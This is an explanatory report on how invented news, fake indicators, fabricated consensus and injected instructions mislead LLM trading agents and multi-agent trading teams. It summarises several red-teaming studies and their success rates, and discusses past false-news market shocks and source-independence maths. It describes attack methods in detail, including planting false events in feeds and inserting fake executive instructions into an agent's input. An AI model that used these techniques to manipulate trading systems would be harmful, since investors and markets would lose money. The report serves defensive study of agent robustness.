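The invented indicators and the invented agreement did not fool GPT-4o. Wang and Saxena attribute this to conflicts with the real market data in its input. That data could not contradict an invented event such as an arrest, and the invented events still changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions.

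GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, did much better on the invented events. The arrest report did not change its decisions on the two stocks where it had no position, but it changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions on the three where it had one. The invented indicators, which had no effect on GPT-4o, changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions.

These differences rest on small samples. Each model made only 75 decisions under attack, and every column except the one for invented events comes from a single text on five stocks. The invented indicators changed 20% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions here and 65% in the main test, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of texts and stocks. Two of the five texts were invented events, so that technique counts double in the last column. If each technique had equal weight, the overall rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which now look similar, would be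 32% and 46%.

GPT-5's answers may also vary more from run to run. Its settings didn't let the team turn down the randomness, so they took the most common of three decisions as its normal one. The 150 unchanged reruns used GPT-4o-mini, so some of the changes in GPT-5's 45% could be random.

Models from other companies were vulnerable too. Wang and Saxena chose the 12 invented events that had worked best on their original agent and tried them on three stocks, with 108 runs per model. When the false item appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed, it changed 46% of decisions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60% by GPT-4o-mini, 70% by GPT-4.1-mini and 72% by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

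The presentation of the items had a large effect on Claude. When the team put the same items at the end of the feed under a label marking them as adversarial, the items changed none of its decisions. The rate fell to 34% for GPT-4o-mini and hardly moved for the other two models. The team changed the label and the position together, so either could be responsible. A real attacker would not label a false report, so a test that does can make a model look much safer than it is. The main test used the label, which suggests that its 62% is too low for items that blend in.

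Zhang and Stadie tested newer models on forecasting. After reading one invented article, Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 75% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, Gemini 3.7 Flash 83%, GPT-5.6 87% and Grok 4.20 97%, compared with 17% when nothing was planted. The invented event was the main reason given in 95% of the explanations they checked, and only 6% included any doubt that it had happened. In another set of questions, the reversal rate fell from 72% for seven-day forecasts to 54% for 30-day ones.

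These percentages exclude forecasts that already agreed with the attacker, so they can't be compared with Wang and Saxena's. They do show that newer models still tend to accept a single invented event. None of the models in either study was its developer's strongest by autumn 2026, so the results don't settle how the best models would behave.

### Small changes to real news

Before anyone built trading agents on large language models, researchers had found that one added item could change a prediction. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three neural networks that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall, in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*. They copied a real tweet, replaced one word with a close synonym and added the copy to that day's tweets. This reversed 12% to 20% of the predictions that had been correct, depending on the network and on how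 they chose the word. Changing a word at random reversed 4.5% to 11.9%.

Replacing the original tweet worked much better than adding an altered copy. Dilution may be part of the reason, since the original is still present when a copy is added.

In a simulation of about two years with $10,000, a strategy based on one of the networks lost money even without an attack, and the altered tweets cost it a further $3,200. The attack chose the replacement word using the network's internal calculations, which an outsider would not normally have. According to IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, academics built the three networks and traders probably didn't use them directly. The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its attack exploited a network's sensitivity to replacing a word with one that means almost the same to a person, whereas the invented arrest would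 alarm a person too.

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM trading agent with slightly altered news. Each day their program altered real news, for instance by changing a figure, reversing a trend or giving a different cause for an event. It kept only the altered items that stayed close to the original and that a detector was unlikely to flag. The program then favoured the kinds of change that had affected the agent's earlier decisions.

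The test covered 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023. The specialised attack changed the agent's decision on 16 days (26.67%), three more than the best of three general-purpose methods, which changed it on 13 (21.67%). The results include no rerun without an attack to show how many decisions would have changed by chance.

It would be wrong to conclude from 26.67% and 62% that the Bitcoin agent was less than half as vulnerable. The two studies tested different things:

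| | Wang and Saxena | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Mostly invented claims, written once | Small changes to real news, adjusted after each round |
| Attacker's access | Can only post text | Can also add text to the agent's instructions |
| Agent | Decides from the current day's input | Remembers earlier news and decisions |
| Test | 15 stocks on one day, 3,750 runs | Bitcoin on 60 days |
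| Decisions changed | 62% | 26.67% |

Some of these differences helped the attack on Bitcoin. It had feedback, and it could write to the agent's instructions, for example to make the agent overconfident or more afraid of losses. Without these two advantages, its success rate fell to 23.33%. The agent's memory also helped, since an altered news item could influence decisions on later days. But small changes to real news are probably less likely to call for a different trade than a chief executive's arrest.

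Dilution by genuine news doesn't explain the lower rate either, because altered items made up 69% of the news that the Bitcoin agent retrieved. Another method in the same study accounted for 73% of the retrieved news but changed only 15% of decisions. This suggests that an attacker gains more from finding a claim that matters to the trade than from filling the feed.

The financial harm was small and inconsistent. The Bitcoin agent earned 23.50% on clean news and 22.27% under Liu and colleagues' attack, but the three general-purpose methods raised its return to between 40% and 53%. The agent made one decision a day for 60 days, so a few lucky trades can outweigh the effect of the false news.

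## Independence: many reports of the same claim

Routine headlines can't outweigh a striking claim, but a second report of the same claim might confirm it. That depends on where the second reporter got the information. Suppose two journalists each phone the bankruptcy court, and both report that a company has filed. The second report is strong corroboration, because a mistake by the first journalist would not cause the second to make the same one. If the second journalist only rewrote the first one's story, the second report doesn't corroborate the first, because it would repeat any mistake about the filing.

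Counting outlets doesn't reveal whether their errors have a common origin. Two newspapers with different owners are not independent on a story that both took from the same news agency, but two reporters at one newspaper can be independent if they spoke to different witnesses. A trading model usually receives the reports without a record of how each outlet got the story. An attacker can even fake the agreement inside a single item, as Wang and Saxena did.

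### The effective number of sources

Suppose that n sources each score a company, and that each score is the true value plus an error. The errors have the same variance σ², a measure of their typical size, and any two of them have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one source's error gives no hint of another's. If r is 1, all the sources make the same error. The error in the mean of the n scores then has a variance of

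σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent sources this is just σ²/n. Correlated sources are therefore as accurate, on average, as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 sources and r = 0.2, the effective number of independent sources is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. Adding 900 more sources with the same correlation raises it only to 5.0.

| Sources | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
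|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

However many sources a firm adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

The formula also works with an average correlation when some pairs of sources are closer than others. For example, five of ten websites might reprint one news agency and the other five another. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 share an agency and have a correlation of 1, and the other 25 have a correlation of 0. The average is 0.44, which gives an effective number of 2.

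A firm could estimate r from its sources' past mistakes, but the estimate would probably be too low for urgent stories that move prices. Ordinary mistakes, such as a mistyped figure, mostly arise separately, but outlets have more reason to copy one another on urgent stories. As a result, r can stay small for years and then rise close to 1 for ten minutes.

The formula describes averages, so it doesn't give the probability that a company has gone bankrupt. A copied report doesn't change that probability, because an outlet that copies without checking would publish the claim whether or not it was true.

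### An old bankruptcy story, September 2008

The parent company of United Airlines filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and the *Chicago Tribune* reported it. Nearly six years later, the article was mistaken for a new one, and the company's share price fell by three quarters within minutes. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs the sequence from press reports and trading data.

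On Sunday 7 September 2008 the article apparently appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. A Google News program scanned it and added it to the search index. Nothing in the text explicitly dated it to 2002. The next morning an employee of a financial information firm found the article while searching the web for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for finance professionals.

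| Time (approximate) | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The summary goes to Bloomberg's service, with a link | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to drop sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
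| 11:29 | Bloomberg publishes its first correction | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

By 11:03 a trader who wanted confirmation could have found the story on a newspaper's website, in Google News, in a research firm's summary and on Bloomberg's terminals. All four came from one article. The copying had also lost the article's date, its most important detail. According to Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008), neither Google's program nor the newspaper's site showed that the story was from 2002. NPR reported at the time that the research firm insisted the search result was dated 8 September 2008, while a *Tribune* spokesman said the content clearly related to 2002.

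The spokesman had a point, because the article gave United's share price as 97 cents, and the shares had opened that morning at around $12. A program that compared the two numbers would have found the problem. Some investors may have made that comparison, since the price had already climbed from $3 to about $8 when Nasdaq halted trading, nine minutes before Bloomberg reported the denial. Others may have just thought that $3 was too cheap.

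Waiting for a more reputable outlet would have made things worse. A model that waited until Bloomberg News ran its own headline would have sold while the price was recovering from its low.

The rest of the recovery was much slower. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the shares would have cost without the false report, using the S&P 500 index of large US companies, an index of airline shares and the price of oil. From the day after the report to the end of that week, the shares traded 19% below this estimate on average. The price reached the estimate on 16 September, the seventh trading day of the episode. The estimate is rough, because the three factors explain only about 40% of the variation in United's returns. But from 16 to 24 September the price differed from it by only 0.3% on average, so the earlier gap is less likely to have been just a fault in the method.

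Carvalho and colleagues tested three possible causes: the shares becoming harder to trade, investors losing confidence in information about United, and the troubles of US banks that month. The data supported none of them. Shares in four other airlines also fell, by 26% to 32% at the worst point, and closed 2.5% to 5.3% down.

The role of algorithms is only partly known. A Google program showed the old article to the person who passed it on, but nobody has shown that trading programs did most of the selling. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Lei and Li, who found that investors heavily used a type of order that trades on several exchanges at once. Trades became more frequent and spread over more exchanges, but they didn't get larger. This is consistent with automated trading, though people can place such orders too. The price began to fall about four minutes after the summary went out,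 long enough for a person to read it and react.

Carvalho and colleagues treat the episode as an accident. An attacker who wanted the same result would only have needed to get a true article in front of readers on the wrong day.

### A headline about tariffs, April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on imports from many countries, and US share prices fell for days. At about 8:30 am on Monday 7 April, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied only that the president would decide. More than an hour and a half later, a report spread that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

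The earliest post journalists found on X came at 10:11 from Hammer Capital, an account with about 1,000 followers. At 10:13 Walter Bloomberg, an account with about 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim. By 10:15 presenters on CNBC, a US business channel, were reading it on air, according to CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025). Less than a minute later it was in a banner on the screen. At 10:19 the news agency Reuters sent an alert that cited CNBC.

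The denial took longer. At 10:33 a CNBC correspondent reported that the White House press secretary had called the claim fake news (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*). By 10:38 a White House account on X had also rejected it. Reuters formally withdrew its alert at 12:28.

Share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures cited in NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025). NewsNation's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* reports that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies, which had been down 1,700 points that morning, rose to a gain of more than 800 and then fell back to a loss of 629. Little of this was visible by the end of the day, when the S&P 500 closed down 0.2% according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report*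 (2025), although other news had moved it in the meantime.

By 10:20 there were many reports of the claim, but together they were worth about one source, since r was close to 1. Reuters, a news agency, had relied on the television channel CNBC, which had used a headline that its own presenters could not trace. Dozens of accounts with blue badges, which X sells to subscribers, had also carried the claim. Benzinga, a financial news service, ran it too and later blamed posts on X, according to 404 Media's *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs*.

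If traders were buying because of the headline, the market's rise was not separate evidence that the headline was true. Yet the people who run the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that they had seen the headline in another account's post and judged it credible because the market was moving, Czopek reports. CNBC was looking for something to explain the same rise.

Hammer Capital's owner later told NBC News that the post was a reaction to CNBC and Reuters, but the Reuters headline the owner cited had appeared nine minutes after the post. A program that ignored the times could have classified the post as a small account repeating a news agency, when the claim had spread from the account to the agency.

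The report's origin is still uncertain. Czopek notes that the market began to rise at 10:09, two minutes before Hammer Capital's post, and the account's owner said that trading desks were passing the headline around then. A screenshot of what looked like a Goldman Sachs note with the same headline also circulated, but the bank told NBC News that it had found no evidence that the note was authentic. The account's owner said publicly that they had traded on the swing, but that alone doesn't show that anyone planted the report, which may have begun as a misreading of the interview.

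A model could not have traced the claim in eight minutes when reporters failed to do it in a day, but it could have detected the warnings. At 10:14 the market news site ForexLive warned that the headline was everywhere but its source was unclear, and a CNBC presenter told viewers almost immediately that the channel was still trying to find the source. A model that only counts reports would have counted both as support for the claim. The recording of the interview, which was nearly two hours old by then, didn't support it.

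It is also unclear how much of the buying was automatic. NBC News noted that many investors use software that reads headlines for signals to buy or sell, but did not estimate its share of the trades. People reacted too. CNN's reporter heard cheers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange at 10:12.

Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China. A developer who labels old headlines by whether they came true within a week would label this one correct, and a model trained on those labels would learn to rate similar headlines as credible.

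### How well markets recognise repeated news

A trading firm could try to remove repeats before counting stories. Research on stock markets suggests that investors already discount repetition, but imperfectly.

Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured each story's staleness by how closely its text resembled the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices reacted less to stale stories. But when a price moved on a day of stale news, it tended to move back over the following week, so some investors had probably treated the news as new. Individual investors traded more aggressively on stale news than on fresh news, and the reversals were larger in the stocks where they were most active.

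Repetition is harder to spot when an article combines facts from several earlier ones. In October 2012 one outlet reported that the drug company Celgene would work with a smaller firm, VentiRx, and another reported that Celgene had obtained an option to buy it. A third then published both facts in one article, which contained nothing new but matched no single earlier article. In *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, Fedyk and Hodson (2019) call such an article a recombination, and they call an article that repeats one earlier story a reprint.

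Forty-one finance professionals read headlines about invented companies and rated how new each one was on a seven-point scale. The reprints and recombinations were equally long and shared the same proportion of words, 81%, with earlier headlines. Genuinely new headlines scored 4.52 on average, recombinations 3.03 and reprints 2.61. Most participants (72%) rated recombinations as newer than reprints, while 19% did the reverse. So the professionals recognised most old news as old, but found it harder when the news came from two sources.

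Fedyk and Hodson then looked for the same weakness in share prices, using 17 million articles that appeared on Bloomberg terminals from 2000 to 2014. They counted an article as old if at least 60% of its distinct words had appeared in the five most similar earlier articles about the company. They classed an old article as a reprint if a single earlier article contained at least 80% of those repeated words, and as a recombination otherwise.

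When recombinations replaced reprints in 10% of a company's news, its share price moved by 0.13 percentage points more on the next trading day, and these larger moves were more likely to reverse within a week. Companies with complicated news may attract more recombinations and also have bigger price moves, which could explain the larger moves but would not so easily explain the reversals. Over the years the market reacted less to old news in general, while the gap between its reactions to recombinations and reprints grew. The journal version, Fedyk and Hodson (2023), reports that the effect held for both good and bad news.

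These articles mostly repeated true facts, and 0.13 points is far smaller than United's fall. The research is more useful for showing what a duplicate filter would miss. A filter that compares each item with the most similar earlier one would have removed most of the tariff posts, because NBC News found identical or nearly identical wording across the accounts. It would be less reliable against an article that combines a false claim with a true fact from another outlet. Copies would be even harder to recognise if a language model wrote several versions of a false report, each from a different angle.

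The same filter would have let the United story through. Ten earlier stories about a major airline may cover only a few days, so a text from 2002 would have looked new. A filter that searched the whole archive would have found the original. But a model that searched the archive for confirmation could have mistaken reports of the 2002 bankruptcy for confirmation of a new one. Many newspapers had reported that bankruptcy, some perhaps from their own inquiries, but their agreement was good evidence only that United had filed in 2002.

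### More sources, more ways in

Adding sources also gives false reports more places to enter. Suppose that each source has a 2% chance of carrying a false report about a company in a given month, and that the sources are independent. A model that acts on any one of ten sources is exposed to at least one false report with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

If the model waits until two of them agree, the probability falls to

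1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 · 0.02 · 0.98⁹ = 1.6%

The second figure is an upper limit because it includes every month in which two or more sources carry a false report, even if the reports make different claims.

| Independent sources | Model acts on any one | Model needs two to agree (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |

A firm that goes from one source to fifty and still acts on the first report becomes far easier to fool. Requiring two sources to agree also protects less as sources are added, so a firm with many sources should require more of them to agree. Accidental errors rarely match, so the true risk is well below the figures in the last column. But someone who plants a report will try to place the same claim in several outlets, and those errors then have a common origin even if the newsrooms never communicate.

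Copying removes most of the protection. With ten sources, there is a 16.7% chance that exactly one carries a false report of its own. The rule of two stops that report only if no other source repeats it. If each of the other nine has a 20% chance of copying it before the model trades, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. The model's exposure then rises from 1.6% to about 16%, close to the 18% it would face if it acted on any single source. If at least one source always copies, the exposure reaches the full 18%.

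Requiring six of the ten to agree would bring it down to about 1%, as long as each outlet decides separately whether to copy the original. The outlets didn't decide separately in April 2025. Reuters copied CNBC, and each outlet that carried the claim made it more believable, so a sixth report might have followed soon after the second.

A better rule would require two reports with different origins, though this would add some delay. A model can apply part of this rule by recording which outlet each report cites. Reuters cited CNBC, so their two reports would have counted as one. CNBC's presenters had told viewers they didn't know where the network's report came from.

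## Different kinds of data: checking a report against other evidence

A model that can't trace where a report came from can still check it against evidence other than news. A hundred copies of the old United Airlines article would all have given the share price as 97 cents, but the exchange's price feed, which is based on trades, would have shown about $12 that morning.

Diversity of kind means that a model uses data produced in different ways. It might combine written text, the prices traders paid, the documents a company must file with a regulator, the company's statements of income, assets and debts, and physical measurements such as satellite images of a factory or counts of ships in a port. Someone who publishes one false post can't directly change all of these.

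Different kinds of data can still come from the same source. A company writes its own press releases, filings and accounts, so a dishonest one can put the same false claim in all three. Prices can also move to match a false post within minutes if traders believe it.

Using several kinds of data can limit the weight of any one of them. Suppose a model gives each of m kinds a score from -1 to +1 and adds them up with weights that sum to 1:

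S = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w_m·s_m

If s₁ is the score for social media, an attacker who controls every post can change s₁ by at most 2, and therefore the total by at most 2·w₁. With four equally weighted kinds of data, that limit is 0.5, however many posts the attacker publishes.

The weights have to suit the scale of each score. In Rizvani and colleagues' system, for example, equal weights would give the news most of the influence, because forecast price changes are much smaller numbers than sentiment scores. An LLM trading agent has no fixed weights, so adding more kinds of data to its input doesn't limit how much the news can influence its decisions.

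Other data can also contradict a report, but a weighted sum doesn't use the contradiction. If the text scores +0.8 and the prices score -0.8, the equally weighted sum is zero, the same as on a day when nothing happened. To use the contradiction, the designer has to add a rule, such as opening no position when the two scores differ by more than 1.

### An invented event may contradict nothing

Other data can expose a false report only if they would look different if the report were true. A model can detect an invented technical indicator by recalculating it from past prices. But if a post claims that police arrested a chief executive last night, yesterday's closing price, the last quarterly accounts and this week's satellite images look the same whether or not the arrest happened.

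This is probably why GPT-4o ignored invented indicators but not invented events in Wang and Saxena's tests. But having the contradicting data is not enough, since GPT-5 also had the real indicators and still often acted on the invented ones.

The price becomes more informative once the market has had time to react. If the shares trade normally for an hour after a widely read report of an arrest, the report is probably false. But a model that waits an hour gives up the chance to trade early on a true report.

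Some of the details that make an invented event convincing also make it easier to check. In the planted report of an arrest, the exchange had halted trading. A live price feed would show whether trades were still going through, but Wang and Saxena's agent received only daily prices. An attacker could leave out the halt, but the report would be less convincing. Similarly, Wang and Saxena point out that vague stories about market sentiment are hard to disprove but don't reliably push the agent in the direction the attacker wants. An attacker who needs a particular trade therefore has to invent a specific event, which a defender can check.

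### False news with genuine prices

Yan and colleagues tested agents that received false news but accurate prices. The agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks for a month. The false news and social media posts described scripted market crises and technological breakthroughs.

The table includes the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe rate of interest divided by the volatility of the returns. A higher ratio means more return for the risk taken.

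| Agent and news | Return | Sharpe ratio | Volatility | Largest holding in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no news | 7.81% | 5.72 | 13.7% | 39% |
| Adaptive, genuine news | 11.59% | 4.34 | 30.2% | 80% |
| Adaptive, fake news | 5.26% | 3.20 | 18.5% | 77% |
| Procedural, fake news | 5.83% | 6.76 | 8.5% | 19% |

Yan and colleagues label the fake-news results "News + Tampered", but in these runs they falsified only the text. The true prices did not protect the adaptive agent, which traded on the scripted crises and breakthroughs and at one point had 77% of its portfolio in one stock.

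Even genuine news lowered the adaptive agent's Sharpe ratio from 5.72 to 4.34, more than half of the total drop to 3.20. The agent used the extra kind of data to make bigger bets. But the test lasted one month, which is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well, and it left out trading costs.

With fake news, the procedural agent earned slightly more than the adaptive one and took much less risk. Yan and colleagues attribute this to its fixed procedure and think the false stories still drove its decisions. It fits that view that the procedural agent had only 27% of its money invested on average, compared with 69% for the adaptive agent. If a false story led each agent to make a stock its largest holding and the stock then fell by 10%, the adaptive agent would lose 7.7% of its portfolio and the procedural agent 1.9%, even though neither had noticed the story was false.

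It is unclear how much harm the constraints prevented. Yan and colleagues call the procedural agent's 5.83% return close to the clean baseline, but they give no result for that agent with genuine news. In the clean runs they used to study other attacks, it earned 0.91% and 0.99%. By that comparison, fake news would have raised its return about sixfold.

The procedural agent did far worse when the false data concerned its own account. Yan and colleagues altered its record of a holding to show the same number of shares no matter how many it sold. The agent kept selling, built up a short position in a rising market and lost 61%. Its reported cash balance rose as it sold, which was inconsistent with an unchanged holding. A program that compared cash with holdings could have stopped the selling early. This attack requires access to the operator's system, so someone who can only publish posts could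 not carry it out.

In another test, a compromised data service sent the adaptive agent false prices and false posts that supported each other. The service reported that Microsoft and Apple had each fallen by about 60% in a day. The agent treated the reported crash as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. When the service reported a rebound the next day, the agent sold everything. A price quote from any other source would have shown that the crash was false.

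### Teams of agents that share a feed

Some designers divide the work among several LLM agents, partly in the hope that one will notice what another has missed. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three kinds of team:

- In the chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to the trader.
- In the team with an aggregator, specialists in company fundamentals, technical indicators and market sentiment reported to an agent that combined their views for the trader.
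- In the debate, three analysts made separate assessments and discussed them for two rounds, and the trader then read the whole record.

All the teams had the same market data, the same news and the same instructions for the final trader. The table shows how often planted text changed the action.

| Planted text | One agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One invented event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
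| Invented technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Invented agreement among several sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| A few facts that all point one way | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Claims about the market's mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

Wang and Saxena think that the aggregator and the risk evaluator compared the planted claim with the real indicators and the other assessments, then passed on a cautious summary. The false story still appeared in the output of at least one intermediate agent in every run, and the attack failed only when the trader declined to act on the summary. But in the debate, the discussion made it look as though three analysts agreed on the story, and the trader followed them.

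The comparison with real indicators can explain why invented ones failed against the aggregator. It explains the failure of the invented event less well, because no indicator contradicts an arrest. The chain also cut success on the invented event to 12%, even though it had no panel of specialists. More likely, the extra step made the claim sound less certain. If so, the same teams might also ignore a genuine arrest, but Wang and Saxena did not test them on a real event of that size.

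The sample is small. The team used eight stocks, one day and one text for each technique, so the 200 runs per layout cover only 40 different combinations of stock and text. The 12% for the invented event is equivalent to one stock in eight.

These rates also compare each team with the single agent's normal decision, which could make a team that rarely trades look better than it is. When Wang and Saxena compared each team with its own normal decision, the rates were 31% for the chain, 10% for the aggregator and 84% for the debate. Without planted text, the single agent and the aggregator team each traded only one stock in eight, which rules out a large difference in how readily they trade but not a small one.

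None of this properly tests whether using different kinds of data offers protection. The specialists had different roles but read the same feed, so one false item reached all of them. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that they did not test separate feeds.

### Teams whose analysts read different data

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, came closer by giving market data, social media posts and news to three separate analysts. They tested four team layouts on Bitcoin and four large US technology and car companies, over 61 trading days in early 2026. They attacked the news analyst by replacing 10% of its articles with invented ones that favoured either buying or selling. They counted an attack as successful only when the team switched to the trade the attacker wanted, and left out days when the team would have made that trade anyway.

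| Model and attacker's aim | Majority vote | Analysts revise after reading one another | Chain | One decision-maker reads all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3, sell | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3, buy | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |

No layout was safest in every row. Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, already chose to buy on most days, so its figures for buying are based on only 45 to 106 decisions.

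Under the majority vote, disagreement between kinds of data can help an attacker. With GPT-4.1, at least one of the other two analysts already favoured buying on 44.6% of the days that counted. On those days, fooling one analyst was enough for a majority, and the attack succeeded at almost exactly that rate. Attacks aimed at selling nearly always failed, probably because the other analysts seldom voted to sell. When Na and colleagues attacked two of the three analysts, the success rate for buying rose to 68.7%.

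Without an attack, the vote also had the largest advantage, earning 12.27 percentage points more than simply holding the assets. Daily planted news in favour of buying cut that advantage to 0.27 points. The single decision-maker's advantage fell from 5.37 points to 1.37.

A separate experiment suggests that the other kinds of data do limit the weight of the news. The experiment used a longer sequence of analysts, researchers, traders and a risk manager. Raising the share of false articles that favoured buying from 10% to 80% of the news increased the attack's success rate from 19.1% of days to 30.6%.

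The invented articles also kept the sentiment scores of the real articles they replaced. A program could have caught some of the fakes by comparing each score with the text, but Na and colleagues describe no such step. A real attacker's article would probably get its own score, so this check would be less useful outside the experiment.

All these protections depend on the last agent in the sequence. When Na and colleagues inserted fake instructions from a senior executive into the risk manager's input, they got the trade they wanted more than 95% of the time, whatever the analysts had concluded. This attack, too, requires access to the system.

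Na and colleagues conclude that a single decision-maker is the most exposed layout on average, whereas the aggregator did best in Wang and Saxena's tests. The conflict is smaller than it looks:

- Wang and Saxena's aggregator wrote a summary before the trader saw anything. Na and colleagues' decision-maker read the analysts' reports directly, so their layout lacked the step that may have done most of the work.
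- The average for the single decision-maker includes an attack that rewrote the market analyst's instructions. That attack succeeded more often against this layout than against any other, but someone who can only publish posts could not attempt it.
- For planted news alone, the single decision-maker did better than the chain in three of the four rows, which is the order that Wang and Saxena found.

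The studies differ more on whether discussion helps. Debate gave Wang and Saxena's agents almost no protection. In Na and colleagues' tests, letting analysts revise their reports after reading one another's produced the lowest attack success rate for buying with GPT-4.1 and the highest with Qwen3. The revisions may have corrected the false report with GPT-4.1 and spread it with Qwen3.

*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, an analysis from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, also reports weaknesses in every role. It tests the same four roles against the same five attacks as Na and colleagues, but on six technology stocks. It is probably an earlier version of the same work, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

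*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for comparing kinds of data. The researchers planted false social media posts about Apple but left the news and the company's fundamentals unaltered. Agents built on GPT-4o-mini then traded Apple shares in a test set in November 2021. The table shows how many percentage points a constant stream of negative posts added to or took from the month's return, averaged over five runs.

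| Layout | 15% of posts false | 75% of posts false |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | -5.2 | -5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | -0.6 | -4.4 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | -0.3 | -1.4 |
| One coordinator looks for good signs, one for bad | -0.5 | -1.3 |
| Three coordinators each compare two kinds of data | +0.1 | -0.8 |

In the last layout, one coordinator compared fundamentals with social media, another compared social media with news, and the third compared news with fundamentals. A final agent combined their views, with instructions to favour agreement between pairs and play down outliers. When 75% of the posts were false, the two coordinators that used social media lowered their forecasts by 0.62 and 0.76 on the system's scale. The third lowered its forecast by only 0.03, because none of its data was false. The final forecast fell by 0.40, compared with 0.59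 for the ordinary team with one coordinator.

Posts that were randomly good or bad did no harm and slightly raised the ordinary team's return. The attack therefore depended on all the false posts pointing the same way.

Sua and colleagues repeated the test with a small Qwen model and report that the layouts ranked in the same order. That is true of the comparison of pairs, which again lost less than one point. But when 75% of the posts were false, the ordinary team lost 6.1 points, more than the single agent's 4.7. Three analysts did not help if the coordinator gave too much weight to one of them.

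The test covered only one stock for one month, and Apple's shares rose that month, so ignoring bad news was the right choice. Sua and colleagues point out that the results might differ in a long falling market, where a stream of bad news could be true. Giving less weight to the outlier would also mean giving less weight to a genuine warning that appeared on social media before news outlets reported it.

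### What a useful check requires

The other data must have a separate origin from the report, and which data to use depends on who might be lying. Company filings are a good check on a stranger's post about the company, but a poor one on the company's own press release. Wang and Saxena suggest that agents could act only on claims the company has signed, such as regulatory filings. They note that a signature proves who made a claim, not whether it is true, and that an early rumour that is true would also be unsigned.

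The model also needs a rule for what to do when the data disagree. The rule could be to wait, trade less or refer the decision to a person. A majority vote is risky because a false signal can break the tie when the genuine signals are evenly split. The rule should also separate data that contradict a report from data that have no bearing on it. For example, unchanged quarterly accounts are not evidence against a report of an arrest, and a model that treated them as evidence would reject true reports as readily as false ones.

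Finally, the data must be recent enough to reflect the event. US rules give a listed company four business days to report that its finance chief has resigned, so the absence of a filing an hour after the rumour is almost no evidence that the rumour is false. Quarterly accounts can be months old, and daily indicators stop at the last close. In the first minutes after a false post, live prices and orders may be the only data recent enough to check it against.

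## False signals in prices and orders

Live orders can help a trading model to check a report, but anyone with a trading account can add deceptive ones.

An exchange keeps a list of waiting orders called the order book. Each is a limit order, an offer to buy at or below a stated price or to sell at or above one. The highest price any buyer offers is the best bid, and the lowest price any seller will accept is the best ask. Depth is the number of shares waiting near those prices. When a new order matches one on the other side, the exchange executes the trade and removes both orders from the book.

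Some trading models use the book to forecast the next few seconds or minutes. One simple signal is the imbalance between the B shares that traders are waiting to buy and the A shares they are waiting to sell:

I = (B − A) / (B + A)

With 1,000 shares waiting on each side, I is 0. If someone adds an order to buy 2,000 more, I rises to 0.5, and a model may predict that the price will go up.

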